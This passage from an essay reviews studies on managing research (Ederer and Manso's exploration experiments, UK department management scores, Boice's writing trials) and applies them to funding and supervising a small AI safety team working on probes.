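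The threat of an early end removed most of the benefit of tolerating failure, and Ederer and Manso acknowledge that this was because of where they set the threshold. A player could reach the 800-franc threshold by following the old manager's advice, so the safest way to stay in the game was to remain in the business district. A funder can easily make the same mistake by threatening to stop a project unless it produces a number that the existing method already reaches.

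The 250-franc payment, which the researchers compare to an executive's golden parachute, seems to have restored some of the exploration. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the last column, which leaves out people whose games ended early. They made up 27% of the group with the payment and 18% of the group without it. If those people count as failures, about 47% of the group with the payment found the school, compared with 37% of the group without it. When the researchers looked at everybody's location at the end of round ten, the difference between these two groups could easily have been due to chance.

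Another objection is that the pay scheme might have worked as a hint, since people told that early profits don't count could guess that the experimenters wanted them to explore. To check this, the researchers showed 70 new people two of the schemes, then rolled a die to assign each person one of them. Of those paid only for the later rounds, 69% ended at the school, compared with 39% of those paid throughout. So the hint was probably not the main cause.

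Nobody seems to have completed a direct repeat of the experiment. A group in Shanghai and Singapore registered one in 2025, *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, with a planned end date of April 2026. The registry lists it as ongoing.

The larger problem is that the experimenters designed a game that rewarded exploring. A much better location existed, people could find it within an hour, and the old manager had mentioned in a letter that nobody had looked. The probe team has no similar hint that a better method exists.

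### How much time makes exploring worthwhile

Ederer and Manso ran a second experiment in which exploring was sometimes a bad idea. Thirty people repeatedly played a two-round game about prospecting for gold. One mountain gave 100 nuggets half the time. The other was rich with probability p, in which case it always gave 100, and otherwise it gave nothing, so one visit revealed which kind it was.

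When p was 35%, 24 of the 30 people tried the uncertain mountain first if only the second round counted towards their pay, and 9 did so if both rounds counted. The payer also did slightly better by ignoring the first round, keeping an average of 91 nuggets instead of 87. But when p was 5%, ignoring the first round left the payer with 59 nuggets instead of 76. Only two people explored, and 17 stayed at home for the round that didn't count. Tolerating early failure leaves the payer worse off when there is nothing promising to try, because people may do less.

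The same game gives a rule for how long a team needs to benefit from exploring. Suppose it lasts n rounds, and ignore the small cost of each trip. Staying on the known mountain earns 50n nuggets on average. Trying the uncertain mountain first, and going back if it turns out to be empty, earns

100pn + 50(1 − p)(n − 1),

which is more than 50n when

p > 1 / (n + 1).

With two rounds, the uncertain mountain needs a better than 33% chance of being rich, compared with 14% for six rounds and about 5% for twenty.

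If the invented probe team can make one serious attempt at a new method every two weeks, a method with a 15% chance of success would be worth trying at the start of a twelve-week project, when six attempts remain. With four weeks left, it would not be worth trying if the team had a known alternative worth half as much as success. The same reasoning applies to people who expect dangerous AI systems within two or three years. They have less time to use whatever they discover, so a new idea has to look more promising before they spend time on it.

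In real research, unlike in the mountain example, one attempt rarely shows whether an idea is sound. If it takes three attempts to find out, exploring takes longer and needs a higher chance of success to be worthwhile. But a good result may be worth far more than twice the known alternative, and then even an unlikely idea can be reasonable to try late in a project. The formula is best treated as a reminder that the right amount of exploration depends on the time left.

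### Management in UK university departments

Unlike those two comparisons, *Herding cats?* (McCormack, Propper and Smith, 2013) looked at ordinary management, such as targets, reviews and promotions. It studied 248 departments at 112 UK universities, covering psychology, computer science, business and English, plus each university's human resources office where possible.

Student interviewers telephoned the head of each department in the summer of 2012 and asked open questions, such as how the department promotes people. They used the answers to score the department from 1 to 5 on each of 17 practices. A second person listened to most of the interviews and scored them independently. The heads didn't know that anyone was scoring them, and the interviewers had no figures on how well the department performed. This method should give more honest answers than a questionnaire in which managers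 rate themselves.

Better-managed departments performed better on average. After allowing for resources and past performance, a department whose overall management score was one standard deviation higher ranked about 2.7 places higher in a national university guide. But the four parts of the score were related to performance in very different ways.

| Part of the score | What it covers | Difference in places in the university guide | Difference in places in the 2008 research ranking |
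|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Hiring, keeping, promoting and rewarding good staff, and dealing with poor performers | +3.8 | +3.5 |
| Operations | Support for developing research, mentoring, and regular improvement | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Monitoring | Tracking the department's results and reviewing individual staff | 0.0 | −2.3 |
| Targets | Meaningful, connected and suitably difficult goals | −1.8 | −0.6 |

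Each figure is for a score one standard deviation higher, and a plus sign means a better rank.

The most research-intensive universities fit this pattern, scoring well above the newest universities on incentives (3.5 against 2.7) but about the same on monitoring and targets. They were no better at removing poor performers, so their higher incentives score came from attracting, rewarding and keeping good people. This agrees with Ouchi's argument that research laboratories depend on whom they hire.

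Targets and monitoring may still be useful. The estimate of zero for monitoring has a margin of error of more than four places in either direction, so it is compatible with a benefit as large as the one for incentives. The two incentives figures are themselves only weakly statistically significant. When McCormack and colleagues looked at monitoring by itself, older universities that monitored better ranked about four places higher in the guide, though not in the research ranking.

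Timing is a more serious problem. The research ranking is from 2008, four years before the interviews, so a department's hiring practices in 2012 can't have caused its rank. The university guide is more recent, but research assessment is one of its two most heavily weighted measures. A department with a strong reputation also finds it easier to attract good applicants and to persuade the university to match an outside offer. Success could therefore lead to a high incentives score, rather than the reverse.

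The economists don't claim to have shown cause and effect, but they think it unlikely that performance drives management. Their argument is mainly about failing departments. A university trying to rescue one would surely add targets and monitoring as well as freedom to hire, and they saw no sign of that. This is a fair point, though it doesn't cover departments that were already doing well. Their control for past performance helps with those, but they appear to have left it out when they split the score into parts.

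A university department is also very different from a four-person project. "Monitoring" here meant practices such as annual reviews and tracking student numbers, and a head of department can score 5 for it without knowing what anyone tried last week. The result is therefore almost no evidence about daily updates, but it does suggest that an organisation with limited management time should look at recruitment before it refines its targets.

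### Robert Boice's writing trials

The closest thing to an experiment on check-ins with academics is a trial on writing that the psychologist Robert Boice published in 1983. He randomly assigned 27 university staff in Albany, New York, who had trouble finishing their papers, to three groups of nine. Everyone met him once a week and recorded how many pages they had written and how many new ideas they had.

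In Boice's study, one group wrote only when they felt like it, then switched to five scheduled sessions a week. A second group started the same way, but then had to produce three pages per session or give $15 to an organisation they hated. The remaining nine people agreed to do only essential writing for ten weeks. The figures below come from Krashen's *Optimal Levels of Writing Management* (2002). Krashen read some of them off Boice's graphs.

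| Condition | Pages a day | New ideas a day | Ideas per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing when they felt like it | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Scheduled sessions | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Three pages a session, with the penalty | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Writers produced about three times as much on a schedule as they had before. Weekly meetings can't explain the increase, because everyone already had them. But the schedule always came second, and no comparison group continued without one, so some of the gain could have come from practice or an approaching deadline.

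The people facing the penalty wrote just over the three pages they needed to avoid it. They reported more than twice as many ideas a day as people on the ordinary schedule, but only half as many per page. Krashen prefers the ordinary schedule because it produced more ideas per page, but the number of ideas a day presumably matters more. A better reason to doubt the penalty's benefit is that people counted their own ideas, and somebody under pressure to look productive may be less strict about what counts as new.

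Sword (2016), in *'Write every day!'*, went back to Boice's original study and found further problems. Boice started with 42 people and 15 dropped out, ten of them from the control group. Nearly all of them blamed the bother of keeping records. The popular claim that the penalty group wrote 16 times as much as the control group is true but uninformative, because the control group had agreed not to write. Nobody has repeated the trial.

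Boice's later trial, reported in *Procrastination, busyness and bingeing* (1989), is more relevant to supervisors. He worked with new academics who put off writing, and concluded that short daily sessions were effective and not too unpleasant. As Sword describes it, one group carried on as usual for a year, a second wrote for about half an hour a day and logged the time, and a third did the same, with Boice visiting unannounced twice a week. The third group produced more than twice as many pages as the second and more than nine times as many as the first.

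That is a very large effect from two visits a week. But Boice hand-picked the ten procrastinators, and he coached them as well as checking on them. He measured pages of rough draft, not finished papers. Krashen adds that people who were visited kept up their output all year, while the others gradually wrote less. In Boice's private practice, clients often went back to their old habits when the sessions stopped.

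Sword also collected answers from 1,323 academics and other university writers in 15 countries. Only 12.8% of the successful writers she interviewed wrote every weekday or tried to, compared with 11.5% of the people who came to her writing workshops, so many people succeed without a daily schedule. Boice was asking whether a schedule helps people who are stuck, so her findings don't contradict his.

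### Recent evidence on managing laboratories

No trial from 2022 to 2026 seems to have randomly assigned research groups to different check-ins, deadlines or milestones. *Mystic Inspiration of Effective Habits?*, an earlier case study of one academic who used goal setting to write more, already noted that there were many opinion pieces on scholarly productivity but few studies that try an intervention and report numbers.

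Recent studies are mostly surveys. In *A national study of postdoctoral research fellows in South Africa* (2025), one researcher described the pressure to produce something by the end of each year, and said that some postdocs respond by favouring quantity over quality and sending papers to "not-very-reputable journals". A single comment can't show how common this behaviour is, but it would be expected when a contract requires a number of papers and a weak journal will accept them quickly.

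A newer survey also supports the writing advice. Nacke reports in the newsletter *The Write Insight* that, among 342 trainees in environmental biology, those who planned regular writing time had more first-author papers than those who wrote mainly before deadlines. The causation may run the other way, since people whose experiments are going well have more to write about each week.

Counting papers is also a poor way to compare laboratories, because scientists produce other things too. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) includes a survey of how often researchers aim to produce different kinds of output, scored from 0 (rarely) to 2 (very often). Journal articles averaged 1.87, compared with 0.70 for materials or methods and 0.47 for products. The paper estimates productivity without counting output. Safety teams would probably give even more varied answers to the survey.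 DeepMind's team helped put probes into Gemini that may matter more than several of the team's papers, but a study that counted papers would miss them.

*Exploit or Explore?* simulates laboratories to estimate the value of exploration, but it does not estimate the effect of any way of managing exploration.

### What carries over to a small safety team

People often cite these studies together as evidence that scientists need more freedom and fewer targets. They vary quite different things.

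| Study | What differed between the groups | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and colleagues | Time horizon, freedom, tolerance of failure, money and prestige, all at once | Papers, citations, change of topic |
| Ederer and Manso | When profits affected pay, and whether low profits ended the game | Exploration and profit |
| McCormack and colleagues | Targets, monitoring and incentives, as the departments already had them | Rankings and student satisfaction |
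| Boice, both trials | Schedules, a quota with a penalty, and visits | Pages, and new ideas in the 1983 trial |

Of these studies, only Boice's varied how closely someone monitored the work, and closer monitoring was associated with more work. In the lemonade experiment, everyone saw their profit after every round. Some people explored more because bad early results cost them nothing, and they also kept better records than the people on a fixed wage. The experiment therefore supports delaying the consequences of failure, but it gives no reason to measure progress less often.

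A safety team can do this without a five-year grant. The probe team and its funder could agree that the team will record every score, that scores from the first six weeks won't affect its funding, and that the funder will judge the project in week eight. Daily posts and the weekly meeting can continue. The supervisor would have to honor this agreement too, because a junior researcher who suspects that a bad score in week three will end up in a reference letter is in the same position as the people paid from the first round.

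The funder could also make stopping less painful. In its one-page report, the team offered to return about $20,000 if its last test failed. The offer was honest, but it means four people would lose two weeks' pay for admitting that the idea doesn't work. The funder could instead let them keep the money, as a small golden parachute, while they write up the result and look for a better question. The experimental evidence for such payments is thin, and a team could abuse them, but two weeks' salary is a small cost for getting an earlier and more truthful answer.

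ARPA-E's quarterly reviews look harsher than this, though they rarely ended a project. A threat to end a project may discourage exploration less than the 800-franc threshold did if the funder rarely carries it out and never ties it to a fixed number, but nobody has tested this.

Teams with short timelines have reason to be stricter than Hughes about when exploration ends. A biologist's discovery after four years of failure will still be useful decades later, but a method for catching deceptive models may be worth much less if it arrives after companies have deployed the models. This favors many short explorations that each end in a decision, as with DeepMind's two-week limit, and much longer ones for the occasional proven researcher.

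Boice's methods suit the write-up more than the investigation. While the probe team is investigating why its probe fails, a quota of pages or experiments would reward whatever is quickest to produce. In the last two weeks, the team has to write up what it found, and pages are roughly what it needs. It could easily try writing for a fixed hour each morning, with a colleague coming by twice a week to ask to see the draft.
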